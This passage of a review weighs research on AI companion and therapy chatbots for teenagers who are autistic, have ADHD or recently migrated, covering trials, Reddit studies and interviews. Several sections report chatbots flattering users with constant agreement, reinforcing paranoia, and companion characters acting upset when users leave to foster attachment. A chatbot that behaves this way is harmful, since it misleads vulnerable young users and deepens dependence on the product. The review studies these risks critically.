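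Sam may also differ from the companions that teenagers use. Fisher points out in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that the researchers instructed Sam to act as an AI friend rather than a human peer, and not to press students for personal details. A commercial companion may claim to be real and encourage attachment more strongly. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that newer models have surpassed. The trial did not test whether a more capable companion would reduce loneliness more or be more likely to keep students from going out.

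None of these accounts of the trial gives separate results for students who were lonelier at the start, were depressed or had come from abroad. Li told Hepburn that researchers do not yet know who can benefit from social chatbots, but suggested that people with very little social contact might. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, also suggests that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

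The result is relevant to recently migrated teenagers because starting university, like migrating, separates people from old friends before they have made new ones. Petrova lists immigrants among the groups researchers hope to study next. But most first-year students can expect to meet people who share their language and timetable. A teenager who is still learning the language may find it harder to meet a friendly stranger and to text them.

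### Three weeks with Replika

A trial of Replika, a commercial companion, also found no overall effect on loneliness, nor on social health or relationships with other people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika every day for 21 days with people who played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the results for the 183 participants.

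The researchers also examined whether participants' desire for social connection mattered. Participants who wanted more connection saw Replika as more human-like, as the theory of anthropomorphism predicts. Those who saw it as more human-like reported larger effects on how they interacted with people. This pattern did not appear with the word games.

This is one of the few signs from an experiment that a companion might affect some people more than others, but the evidence is weak. Participants judged the effects on their own social lives, and someone who has grown fond of Replika may be quick to credit it. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people wanted connection or how human Replika seemed to them. They also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, so the trial could not show what happens when a teenager confides in a companion about self-harm.

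Neither trial suggests that companions are addictive for most people. Four weeks after the Replika trial, a follow-up found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The UBC researchers kept the chat rooms open for an extra week. According to Hepburn's interview, 14% of Sam's users continued, compared with 33% of the students with human partners and 3% of the journal writers.

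The averages could still hide serious problems for a few people. If about half of the 183 participants used Replika and one in twenty of them became dependent on it, that would be four or five people, whose scores would barely change the group's average. The trials also gave companions to people who may never have looked for one. People who seek one out because they lack company may respond differently.

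404 Media describes a four-week experiment from March 2025 by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which heavier daily chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less time with people. The researchers assigned different kinds of conversation, but participants largely decided how long to chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether heavier use caused these outcomes.

### Chatbots built to reduce distress

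The results are better for chatbots designed as treatments. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomized trials of chatbots that aimed to reduce distress or improve health habits among people aged roughly 15 to 39. Most of the chatbots taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. On average, people who used a chatbot ended with distress scores 0.35 standard deviations lower than people in the comparison groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user was doing better than about 64% of the comparison group. The improvements were similar for depression (0.43), anxiety (0.37) and stress (0.41).

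These figures probably overstate the chatbots' benefits. When researchers compared the chatbots with an active alternative, such as usual treatment, the difference was not significant. Feng and colleagues judged 25 of the 31 trials to be at high risk of bias, and in more than half of the trials, over a fifth of the chatbot users dropped out. The results for anxiety also varied widely between trials, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found no significant improvement.

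Few of the trials focused on school-age patients. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on chatbots for people aged 11 to 24 in clinical settings and found ten studies. Seven of them examined whether the chatbots were acceptable and practical, but a teenager may like a chatbot and use it as instructed without feeling any less depressed.

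Feng and colleagues checked whether the benefit depended on how unwell people were. The effects on overall distress were larger in trials that recruited people with symptoms or a diagnosis than in trials with the general population. People with more symptoms have more room to improve, which could account for much of the difference. This comparison between trials was not randomized, and the trials also used different chatbots and comparison groups. In their separate analyses of depression and anxiety scores, Feng and colleagues do not list participant type among the factors that significantly changed the effect.

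Comparisons within a single trial avoid some of these problems because everyone receives either the same chatbot or the same alternative. In two trials in the review, people with more severe symptoms at the start benefited more. But one trial concerned distress about self-image or appearance and the other digestive symptoms, so neither directly tested people with anxiety or depression. In a third trial, a chatbot's effects on stress and social activity differed by ethnicity, but ethnicity does not show whether someone migrated recently.

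Together, these results give some reason to think that distressed people benefit from therapy chatbots at least as much as others do. They don't fit the idea that every chatbot is riskier for depressed people than for other people.

### Conversation practice for autistic people

The clearest benefit for autistic people comes from a program that teaches one narrow skill. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested Noora, a chatbot that gives users practice in responding to other people's feelings. Noora presents a statement, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user decides whether it is positive, negative or neutral, then types or speaks a reply. Noora marks the reply right or wrong and, if it is wrong, shows a better example.

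The trial included 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35, with an average age of about 18. Half of them practiced with Noora for four weeks, responding to ten statements a day, five days a week, while the others waited to start. Each participant had a 20-minute conversation with a person before and after the four weeks. *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the Noora group's share of empathetic replies rose from about 17% to 51%, while the waiting group's barely changed. The improvement in conversations with people matters because skills learned with technology often fail to transfer to everyday life.

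The result is promising but uncertain. After a malfunction, the researchers removed the first ten people assigned to Noora and recruited ten replacements, matching them to the waiting group in order of arrival. Up to two-thirds of the final Noora group may therefore have joined without random assignment. The waiting group received no practice, so the trial cannot show whether Noora works better than practicing with a worksheet or a patient relative. FindATrial's *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism* lists an estimated enrollment of 540 for the registered trial, though Koegel and colleagues write that they set the number at 30 in advance.

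A second study tested Noora with three autistic interns aged 19 to 22 at a hospital. Dolan reports that job coaches made everyday remarks, such as mentioning a mistake at work, and recorded the interns' replies. All three improved soon after they began practicing. The first intern's replies were empathetic about half the time before practice and 75% to 100% of the time afterward. Three people are too few to estimate how well Noora would work for others, but the researchers started each intern at a different time, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

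More empathetic replies do not necessarily lead to friendship. As Koegel and colleagues and Dolan describe them, neither study shows that participants became less lonely or made more friends. If Milton is right that both sides misunderstand each other, Noora also trains only one of them. The participants had asked for this kind of help, so the training may have served their own goals. The result might be worse for an unwilling teenager whose parent imposed it.

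### Trials with people who have ADHD

There is less evidence on ADHD. Feng and colleagues' review includes two trials that measured ADHD symptoms, both of scripted apps that taught mindfulness and ways of coping with stress. The review combined their results with those for other kinds of distress, so it gives no separate estimate for ADHD. In one trial, symptoms fell more among people who used the chatbot more often. That might mean practice helps, but people whose attention was improving may also have found it easier to keep practicing.

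Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis (2026) reached more optimistic conclusions in a broader review, *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, which covered 24 randomized trials with people who had ADHD, autism, learning disorders or cognitive impairment. They report improvements in attention, self-control, emotion regulation and social skills. However, the trials tested tutoring systems and adaptive training programs as well as chatbots, and the researchers caution that the effects may not be comparable across diagnoses. Results from short attention-training exercises also provide little evidence about how teenagers with ADHD are affected by chatting with a companion late at night.

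### Why the benefits may not transfer to companions

These trials of structured tools are not good evidence that AI companions help anxious or autistic teenagers, because open-ended companions often lack or even reverse the features that make such tools useful.

Noora's creators prepared its opening statements in advance so that the program could not invent an inappropriate one (Stanford University, 2025). A day's practice consists of ten statements, although users may continue. Unlike a sycophantic companion, Noora tells users when they are wrong. If an autistic boy replied "okay" to a statement about a twisted ankle, Noora would mark the reply as lacking empathy and suggest asking whether it hurts. If he gave a classmate the same reply and complained to a sycophantic companion that the classmate was upset, it might tell him that the classmate was too sensitive. He would feel better, but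 he would probably give the same reply next time.

Lynn Koegel, who led the research, told Dolan that her team did not design Noora as a replacement for a friend or for open-ended conversation. She also warned that most commercial programs for autistic people lack scientific testing and that some may do harm.

Therapy chatbots differ from companions in similar ways. They typically offer a lesson, an exercise and a reason to return the next day. Of the 31 trials that Feng and colleagues reviewed, 18 used chatbots with safety measures such as crisis hotline details or monitoring for suicidal thoughts. The researchers running the trials also knew who was using the chatbot and for how long. A teenager using a companion alone at night has no such supervision, and the company may earn more if she keeps using it.

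The technology differs too, since only three of the 31 trials mainly tested generative chatbots, which compose new replies as ChatGPT does. Most of the others followed a script or selected from prepared answers. The generative chatbots had the largest average effect on overall distress, but their effect on depression varied so much that it was not statistically significant. The American Academy of Pediatrics concludes from this review and other research that there is not enough evidence to say definitively whether generative chatbots can help young people's mental health.

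In their review, Li and colleagues distinguish therapeutic chatbots from companions and warn against generalizing from one to the other. They found the strongest evidence for short-term relief of symptoms with therapeutic chatbots, while evidence that companions reduce loneliness over time is still emerging. The same caution applies to harms, so if a companion makes an anxious girl more isolated, that is no reason to take away an app that helps her practice ordering lunch in the cafeteria.

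A teenager could get some of the same structure from a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT by asking for ten practice remarks, honest feedback on each reply and a firm end to the session. That might work about as well as Noora, but the Noora trials did not test it. The teenager would also have to stick to the plan, which may be hardest for those who have trouble stopping or who want reassurance more than practice.

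## Interviews and online posts by autistic users, users with ADHD and heavy teenage users

People find uses for chatbots beyond those that researchers choose to test in experiments. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an autistic user who typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" into ChatGPT and wrote afterward that it had helped. An account like this shows that a use exists and how it might work, but not how common it is, because people who got nothing from ChatGPT have less reason to post about it. It also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the relief, since the distress might have passed anyway. Most such accounts by autistic people and people with ADHD come from adults or from people whose age nobody checked.

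### What autistic people use ChatGPT for

Ma and colleagues found 6,013 posts on Reddit, X and Tumblr from January 2023 to September 2025 that contained both "ChatGPT" and a term such as "autistic" or "Asperger's". A language model filtered out 2,029 posts that were irrelevant or not about the writer's own experience, which left 3,984. One researcher labeled excerpts from these posts, 239 about benefits and 50 about risks, and grouped them into themes with the rest of the team.

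These totals count labeled excerpts rather than people, and someone who relies on ChatGPT too much may not see it as a problem, so the totals do not show that benefits outnumber harms by almost five to one. The researchers did not know the writers' ages, and many of the posts they quote are about work. The search also required the word "ChatGPT", so it would have missed an autistic 15-year-old who writes only about Character.AI.

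The most common benefit (36% of the benefit excerpts) was translation between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. Users pasted in confusing messages to check for sarcasm or hidden meanings, and had ChatGPT soften the messages they wrote. One user wanted to tell a colleague that three requests in a week had produced only a vague promise, and ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead. Some people used it to speak for them when they couldn't talk.

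Ma and colleagues pair translation with the risk of masking, the tiring effort of hiding autistic traits to fit in. One user relied on ChatGPT more and more because it worked, and eventually could not send an email without it. Other people seemed to be dealing with an algorithm instead of the user, who called this "the ultimate masking". Surveying users only on whether ChatGPT was helpful would miss this problem, because this user came to depend on it through repeated success.

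Planning made up 24% of the excerpts about benefits. People typed in their unsorted thoughts and asked ChatGPT to organize them, or listed everything they had to do and asked where to start. Ma and colleagues argue that users could lose the ability to plan alone, but none of the three risk themes they found in the posts was about planning.

Another 19% of the benefit excerpts concerned emotional support. Users turned to ChatGPT during meltdowns, or asked it the same question repeatedly to avoid wearing out the people they loved. They also found it restful to be able to reply bluntly without offending anyone. However, Ma and colleagues report that ChatGPT's agreeable replies can reinforce paranoia and obsessive medical research, and they suggest that autistic users may be unable to tell emotional validation from factual confirmation.

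The quoted posts are weak support for that last claim because they suggest that at least some autistic users recognize sycophancy. One writer warned others that ChatGPT is "coded to agree with you", and another called it irresponsible to use a chatbot for a mental health diagnosis. The risk may still be real, since people who have been misled are less likely to post warnings.

The remaining benefit excerpts (21%) were about identity. One person first learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic, and a professional confirmed it a year later. Another had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria and became certain they were autistic. They may be right, but a chatbot that tends to agree is a poor way to check. This also complicates the study, because some of its "self-identified" autistic users may have identified themselves with ChatGPT's help.

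Some users gave up ChatGPT because they objected to its environmental impact or its use of other people's work, even though it made their lives easier. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an autistic sense of justice, but many non-autistic people have the same objections.

### Getting started with ADHD

Research on ADHD shows how a chatbot can be both a planner and a companion. For *Not Just Me and My To-Do List*, Chen, Meng and Nie (2026) interviewed 22 adults aged 18 to 55, seven of whom were 18 or 19. Sixteen had a clinical diagnosis of ADHD, and six strongly identified as having it.

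Almost all of them struggled to start tasks, including ones they wanted to do. A 22-year-old office worker would lie in bed wanting to brush his teeth until a friend phoned and told him to get up. Others made plans based on their rare days of intense focus, then blamed themselves when they failed to keep to them. Emotional difficulties were hard to separate from trouble with organization, since one critical comment in the morning could ruin the day's work.

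Some participants used a chatbot the way the office worker used his friend. They asked it to play a fictional character, then reported their progress to it. This seems to help because users feel that someone is waiting to hear how it went. It differs from having the chatbot do the planning, because the user still has to do the task and has a reason to finish it. A student who reports each finished paragraph to a favorite character would be hard to classify in a survey that separates "schoolwork" from "companionship".

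Several people worried about becoming dependent on AI or other productivity tools, or about using planning to avoid work. A 23-year-old teacher who found it helpful to report to AI also said he sometimes spent longer organizing his to-do app than doing the task. His example is about an ordinary app, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

Some interviewees were ashamed of needing help repeatedly, which may make a chatbot easier to ask than a friend. One 19-year-old student expected his friendships to fail and kept making new ones as replacements. A chatbot might relieve some of the strain on his friendships, or he might use it as another replacement.

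Participants wanted future tools to break tasks into small steps and adjust plans to their mood. A 19-year-old student hoped the system would send her prompts so that she would not have to remember to open it. This feature would be useful in a planner, but in a companion it could draw a teenager back into a conversation she had managed to leave.

### An ADHD assistant designed with its users

A project in the United Kingdom asked people with ADHD what they would want from a chatbot made for them. Bryant, Hallett and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People*, worked with nine people with ADHD and four parents, nearly all in England. The assistant is meant for people aged 16 to 25, but every group member whose age is known was at least 18, and some were much older than the intended users.

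In workshops, they asked for:

- short, plain explanations and step-by-step advice, without information they already knew
- control over the assistant's appearance, its tone and the amount of detail
- trustworthy sources
- language that validates people and avoids words such as "deficit" outside clinical definitions
- advice that takes account of a user's culture, other health conditions and stage of life

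They had mixed feelings about reminders and "streaks", which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. These could keep people engaged but also make them feel pressured and guilty. This fits Chen and colleagues' interviews, in which people already blamed themselves for abandoned plans. A companion that makes users feel guilty for missing a day could be especially unpleasant for someone with ADHD.

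Three people with ADHD and three parents then tried a prototype assistant based on GPT-4o and supplied with official British health guidance. They generally liked its answers but could not tell where the information came from. It was mainly the parents who noticed that some of its advice about getting care was too optimistic. A 16-year-old using the assistant alone might not have known that, and could have blamed herself when the recommended route did not work.

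When Bryant and colleagues offered alternative designs, people often asked for both. But providing that much customization could mean a long settings menu, which is itself an obstacle for someone who is easily distracted. Personal advice also requires the assistant to remember personal information, which creates a privacy risk. The group did not ask for a place to share thoughts and feelings, although participants in a similar project had, so their requests are a better guide to designing an information tool than a companion.

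### How easy access becomes attachment

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a September 2026 study of Reddit posts, provides the most detailed accounts of attachment. The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities and used keywords to find those about heavy reliance on chatbots. A language model identified writers who were probably 13 to 17 from clues such as a stated age or a mention of parents and exams, but nobody verified their ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labeled teen-relevant were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The final analysis covered 3,930 posts by 3,523 people.

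The themes suggest that easy access may lead to attachment, although the researchers inferred this sequence from different people's posts and did not follow any individual over time. It begins when a teenager needs support and nobody suitable is available, perhaps because parents are busy, friends don't know what to say, or an appointment is weeks away. The chatbot answers at once, and the teenager feels freer to talk because no person is there to judge. Some users benefited at this stage. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and found it less awkward than with a person. Another practiced romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt.

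The researchers trace attachment to the way the chatbot's replies fit what the user has just written, its memory, which gives them a shared past, and its stable personality, which makes it seem like someone in particular. Together these features make the relationship feel mutual. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it was not real. Some characters also acted upset when users said they would be away. Telling teenagers that a chatbot has no feelings may therefore do little good if it is designed to act as if it does.

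In the accounts of dependence, the chatbot took time from sleep, schoolwork and friends. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another did well in several hard classes but didn't enjoy it and kept thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Attachment also gave the companies power over their users. One person kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and others copied old conversations into new accounts to keep a character going. One user said it felt like a death when an update changed a character's personality.

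About 44% of the Reddit posts fell under a theme about the moral, social and academic harms of dependence. The search favored posts that combined attachment with distress or described attempts to recover from overuse, so the figure does not estimate how many teenage users are dependent. For the same reason, these accounts do not conflict with the short trials, which found little sign of addiction in most people.

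Gong and Li (2026), in *The adaptive ecological trap*, describe a similar path using interviews with teenagers whose ages they knew. They spoke to 38 students aged 12 to 18 at two schools in central China. Teachers nominated students who seemed dependent on AI, and the researchers kept those who answered yes to at least four of six questions, such as whether they felt upset after a day without it. The model they developed has four stages:

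1. A student has an unmet need, an appealing tool and little guidance. One 11th grader was weak in physics but feared that his teacher would call him stupid if he asked for help.
2. The student turns to AI for answers or comfort. A ninth grader told it secrets because her parents might lecture her.
3. The student feels less able to cope without it. A 10th grader said that AI quickly soothed any bad feeling, but a quarrel with a friend could depress him for days.
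4. The weaker skills make the original problem worse, so the student relies on AI even more.

The last two stages add to the theory of compensatory use, which explains why lonely teenagers turn to chatbots but not why they might find it hard to stop. However, these stages also have the weakest evidence. The 10th grader may always have taken quarrels badly, and one interview is not enough to tell whether AI made him more sensitive. The researchers also selected students who already seemed dependent, so they would have missed a girl who confided in a chatbot every night for a month and then got bored. This may make the path look more inevitable than it is.

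Neither study selected teenagers by diagnosis, and people selected for other reasons tell similar stories. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, includes one person who sought reassurance but felt only brief relief, one who mourned a change in ChatGPT's responses and one who spent more than 12 hours a day with AI. Similar stories from autistic users would therefore not show that autism makes these experiences more likely.

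### Accommodation or isolation

People who see chatbots as an accommodation for autistic users argue that these users have good reasons for choosing them. The preprint *Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?* attributes much of autistic adults' loneliness to social settings that do not accommodate them, rather than to a lack of interest in people. If a girl avoids the cafeteria because the noise is painful, the chatbot did not cause her isolation, and a quiet exchange with it may be the only conversation she can manage at lunch.

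Outsiders may also misjudge whether an autistic teenager is isolated. *Loneliness Not the Same as Being Alone*, from Cincinnati Children's, describes a survey of 241 autistic young people, which suggested that they care more about the quality of social contact than its frequency. White, Tecwyn and Petty (2024) reviewed how autistic young people describe loneliness and found that most accounts of connection rely on non-autistic ideas of friendship. Neither study was about AI, but both suggest that the number of friends or hours spent alone may be a poor measure of harm. A boy who sees one close friend every two weeks may be content, and may have been just as content before he started using an AI companion.

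The best example on this side is Elías López, a 34-year-old autistic man interviewed for Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*. He found it hard to talk to people about his autism, so he practiced with Paradot, a companion app. He then told people that he was autistic, and they reacted better than he had feared. The practice led to conversations with people, as Koegel's team intended with Noora, but López used a commercial companion and had no researcher to guide him. But he is only one adult, and he was unusually alert to the app's faults.

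But Catherine Lord, a clinical psychologist who specializes in autism, told Scientific American that companions could further isolate users who have no guidance from a trained therapist. She also thinks there is too little data to show that the apps help autistic people. Valentina Pitardi, who studies the emotional effects of companion apps, warned that the apps' constant agreement could push users toward bad choices. López himself complained that the apps agree with everything.

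These concerns are reasonable, but the strongest evidence of harm comes from autistic users, particularly the one who could no longer send an email without ChatGPT. That user may have had enough company, but other people were getting to know a version of them that ChatGPT had written. The evidence that companions isolate autistic people is weaker, consisting mostly of expert concern and individual stories much like those of other users.

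The two sides disagree less about particular uses than they seem to. An adult who has ChatGPT soften an angry email to a colleague is masking, but doing so may help them keep their job. For a teenager who has it rewrite every message to a new friend, the benefit is smaller and the harm may be greater, because the friend never learns how she really talks. It would be a good sign if she used the chatbot less as she came to trust him, and a bad sign if she could no longer write to him without it.

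Ma and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could help an autistic person communicate without masking by leaving her words alone and adding a note for the reader, explaining for example that directness is a sign of honesty, not hostility. Both people would then have to adapt, as Milton's account of mutual misunderstanding implies they should. The note would also reveal something about how the writer communicates, which a teenager with unkind classmates might reasonably refuse to share.

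None of the studies described here interviewed autistic teenagers about AI companions, though such work may exist. Meduri and colleagues cite participatory research on a voice assistant for autistic adolescents, but the assistant was meant to help with everyday life, not to provide company. For *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (2026), Giri, Brady and Marathe interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults, including some with autism or ADHD. These adults' experience may not match that of a 14-year-old who uses a chatbot while still working out how she wants to talk to people and whether she needs to hide that she is autistic.

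## Indirect evidence on recently migrated young people

Almost none of the studies described so far focus on recently migrated teenagers, so most conclusions about them rest on studies of other people. How much weight a study deserves depends on how closely its participants fit three criteria: being teenagers, having migrated recently and using chatbots for personal reasons.

### Displaced Ukrainian teenagers

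The closest match on all three counts is a small study of young Ukrainians in Poland and Slovakia. *How Children Displaced from Ukraine Use and View AI* (Notté and Veldhuizen-Ochodničanová, 2026) reports on one focus group in each country, with 24 teenagers aged 14 to 17 and three people aged 18 to 21. In *Displaced Ukrainian children use AI every day but overestimate existing safeguards*, Terre des Hommes Netherlands, one of the two child protection charities behind the research, calls it one of the first studies of how displaced children use AI.

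The participants mostly used chatbots for schoolwork, entertainment and making images, but some also sought comfort. One said AI could improve your mood at a difficult moment, and another said ChatGPT could be a friend to someone who had none. Others objected that real friends are always better. A girl in Poland had discussed her mental health with ChatGPT and now advised against doing so, because ChatGPT was not a specialist and had no human experience.

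In a separate meeting in Warsaw, fourteen professionals who work with displaced Ukrainians, including lawyers and social workers, described more serious conversations. Some of the young people they knew of had talked to chatbots about self-harm or suicide attempts. The professionals blamed displacement, which had left these teenagers with fewer friends and trusted adults nearby. Their accounts are second-hand, though, and people in these jobs mostly meet teenagers who are already in trouble.

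Their explanation is the compensatory one, but the study cannot test it because no Polish or Slovak classmates took part. The only comparison is with children elsewhere in the wider project, which, according to Terre des Hommes Netherlands' *Launch of Our New Report*, held focus groups with 155 children and young people, including groups in Cambodia, Nepal, the Philippines and Kenya. In its summary, the organisation notes emotional use of chatbots among isolated children, particularly the displaced Ukrainians. But a teenager in Warsaw and one in Nairobi differ in many ways besides displacement.

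The Ukrainians may not have been typical newcomers either. Many children displaced from Ukraine have continued their Ukrainian schooling online, which gives them less contact with local classmates. Notté and Veldhuizen-Ochodničanová do not report when each participant arrived, and some could have been abroad for nearly four years. A teenager who talks to a companion every night might also not admit it in front of a dozen peers. The study shows that some displaced teenagers use chatbots for comfort and have doubts about it, but not how many use them this way or whether it helps.

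### Ethnicity and home language

Much larger surveys record ethnicity, but their results are only indirect evidence about migrants. Okechukwu and colleagues found that Asian students in England were more likely than White students to use chatbots for mental health support, and the University of Ottawa reports more emotional use among racialized students in Ontario.

Ethnicity categories do not separate recent migrants from people whose families settled generations ago. For example, two girls at a school in Liverpool may both tick "Pakistani". One is a British citizen who grew up speaking English, with grandparents who settled in the city in the 1960s and cousins a few streets away. The other came from Lahore last spring without her mother, is still learning English and does not know whether she can stay. They differ in language, legal status and family situation, which are the main reasons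 to expect migration to matter. A Ukrainian refugee in the same class would count as White, the group with which researchers compare the other two.

Ethnic averages can also hide differences between recent migrants and others in the same ethnic group. Suppose one Asian student in ten has recently arrived, and 8% of these newcomers use a chatbot for support, compared with 4% of other Asian students. The average for all Asian students would be 4.4%, only slightly above the 4% for those who aren't newcomers, even though newcomers are twice as likely to use one.

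Home language is a somewhat better indicator of recent migration, but researchers do not always use it. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 for eSafety, the national online safety regulator. The researchers made sure to include children who speak a language other than English at home, and 280 took part. They compared children by age, gender, sexuality and disability, and found that 17% of those with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a purpose-built companion, against 7% of those without any disability. They did not report a comparison by language, although the 280 children outnumbered the 150 with a mental health condition. A comparison by language would still have been an imperfect measure of recent migration, because it would have included children born in Australia to Vietnamese-speaking parents and missed English-speaking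 children who had just arrived from Ireland.

### Children left behind in China

In China, millions of children are separated from parents who migrate for work, but do not have to adapt to a new language or country themselves. *From Adversity to Short Video Addiction* defines left-behind children as those separated from at least one parent for six months or more, and cites an estimate of 66.9 million in 2020. Of these, 41.8 million lived in rural areas, where they made up 38% of all children.

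The separation often goes with distress. *Impact of Family Environment in Rural China*, a survey in the rural south, found symptoms of loneliness in 49.7% of left-behind children, compared with 14.8% of other children. The figures for depression were 49.2% and 13.9%. The theory of compensatory use therefore predicts that left-behind children will turn to chatbots more than other children do.

Many Chinese students chat with AI or share their feelings with it. Zou (2026), in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*, describes a survey of more than 8,500 primary and secondary students, of whom just over 60% had used AI. More than 35% use it in this way. That is almost certainly a percentage of AI users, because 71% reportedly use AI for homework, which is more than had used it at all. It would be a little over a fifth of all students.

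Left-behind children may find it harder to get access to AI companions, however, even though loneliness may give some of them more reason than city children to want one. In another national survey, which Sixth Tone covered, 20.5% of urban minors used AI-enabled devices, compared with 8.1% of rural minors.

Being young is all these children share with the recently arrived 15-year-old. They have not moved, and some are much younger than 13. None of these figures shows how many of them use companions. The loneliness figures suggest only that a newcomer separated from her parents may be lonelier than one who came with them. Children who moved to a city with their parents would be a closer match, but the figures do not cover them separately.

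Designers have built AI tools that try to bring left-behind children closer to their distant parents. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026) lists a bedtime storytelling tool for these children and their parents, and *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) cites an AI-powered sandbox that helps children and parents talk about feelings. A refugee whose mother is in another country might gain more from a tool like these than from an AI companion that offers to be her friend.

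### International students

International students who use chatbots are also recent migrants, but they are adults. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 60 international students, whose average age was 26. More than half were studying for a PhD, and 56 had used AI to help them adapt. The table shows which problems the students named, how many AI users used AI for each kind of problem, and how useful they found it.

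| | Named as a challenge | Used AI for it | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and social life | 75% | 82% | 3.80 |
| Studying | 43% | 86% | 4.27 |
| Paperwork and practical tasks | 29% | 86% | 4.04 |
| Stress, loneliness and mental health | 39% | 20% | 3.63 |

Students described their challenges in their own words but chose their uses of AI from a list. People usually tick more items on a list than they would mention unprompted, so the first two columns are not strictly comparable. This makes the last row more striking, because stress and loneliness were the only problems that fewer students took to AI than had named as challenges. Only 11 students had used AI for them, too few for a reliable usefulness score.

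The result is evidence against a simple version of compensatory use, in which lonely newcomers turn to chatbots for company. These students mainly wanted help with forms and essays. But the percentages probably do not apply to teenagers. A doctoral student chose to move, usually speaks good English and has a university office to call. A 14-year-old refugee may have none of these advantages, and her parents may deal with the visa forms.

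The students' reasons for using chatbots seem more likely to apply at any age. Nourian and colleagues interviewed 14 students, including one who felt less lonely after some random conversation with AI. Another preferred it to people because it would not get annoyed when the student failed to understand. Because her parents were asleep in another time zone, a third asked ChatGPT whether a piece of fish was still good. But one student said they would be "creeped out" by an AI that tried to become a friend.

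International students who imagine a better chatbot often want it to introduce them to people. For *Navigating Transitions*, Xu, Blijenburg and colleagues (2026) held design workshops with eight students aged 19 to 31 in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. One suggested pairing newcomers with local or more experienced students. Another imagined asking the chatbot how to make friends and getting a link to a WhatsApp group for everyone who had asked the same thing. Nobody tested these ideas, but they fit the trial in which texting a peer made first-semester students less lonely, but chatting with a supportive AI did not.

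A chatbot that speaks a newcomer's first language could comfort her but also make it easier to put off meeting her classmates. Nourian and colleagues cite research suggesting that international students who rely on friends and family at home feel less lonely but may adapt more slowly. Other research they cite found that friends from the host country helped most with adaptation. Applying these findings here is speculative because it assumes that chatbots affect teenagers the way contact with friends and family at home affects adults.

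*Acculturation Experiences of Adolescents and Nonsuicidal Self-injury Behaviour* describes inconsistent research on adolescent immigrants. Some studies found more mental disorders and suicide risk than among local teenagers, while others found no significant difference, so a newcomer is not necessarily distressed. The studies suggest that any extra risk depends on where the teenagers came from, where they settled and what their families are like, but they do not concern chatbots.

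### Distress in another language

A chatbot can respond safely to a crisis only if it detects one, which may be harder when the user is a recently migrated teenager. The chatbot may process her language less accurately than English, and she may switch languages mid-sentence, as many bilingual people do. She may also use an idiom of distress, an expression for suffering that people in her culture understand but that misleads when translated word for word. For example, a Persian speaker who misses her family may write that her heart has become tight, which a chatbot could interpret literally and mistake for a chest complaint.

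Nourian and colleagues' interviews contain some signs that chatbots are uneven in both ability and tone. One student found a chatbot less intelligent in Farsi than in English and wished it were more reliable. A Chinese speaker thought that AI expressed emotions more accurately in Chinese, but found replies from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, condescending in a way that reminded them of social attitudes at home.

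Most of the students avoided the problem by writing in English. Of the 56 who had used AI, 46 wrote to it only in English, and two used their native language. A 13-year-old who has been learning English for six months cannot do the same, so she would probably have more difficulty than these adults did.

None of these studies measured how often a chatbot misses a suicidal message in another language, in mixed-language text or in an idiom of distress, though such tests may well exist. If a hypothetical chatbot recognized 95 of 100 suicidal messages in English but 80 of 100 equivalent messages in Dari, it would miss four times as many in Dari (20 rather than 5), even if Dari speakers were no more distressed or easily influenced than anyone else. A company that tested only in English would not detect this difference.

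In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), practitioners who support children with a background of forced migration asked for robots that work in several languages and do not rely on speech alone, since children differ in how well they know the language of their new country. They were discussing robots that assess children's wellbeing, but a text chatbot relies on words even more than these robots do.

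### Immigration status and family details

For some migrants, the possible consequences of telling a chatbot a secret include deportation. One interviewee in Nourian and colleagues' study worried that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, would get what she typed and try to send her home. She also wondered whether her family in India could see it. Participants with such fears kept their chats short and avoided personal subjects such as mental health.

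The interviews are evidence that people are afraid, not that immigration officers have obtained anyone's chats. That fear can still do harm. An undocumented boy who believes that the government reads his messages may say nothing about wanting to die, so the chatbot can't direct him to help. Reassuring him that his chats are private would be wrong if the company stores them and a court could order it to hand them over.

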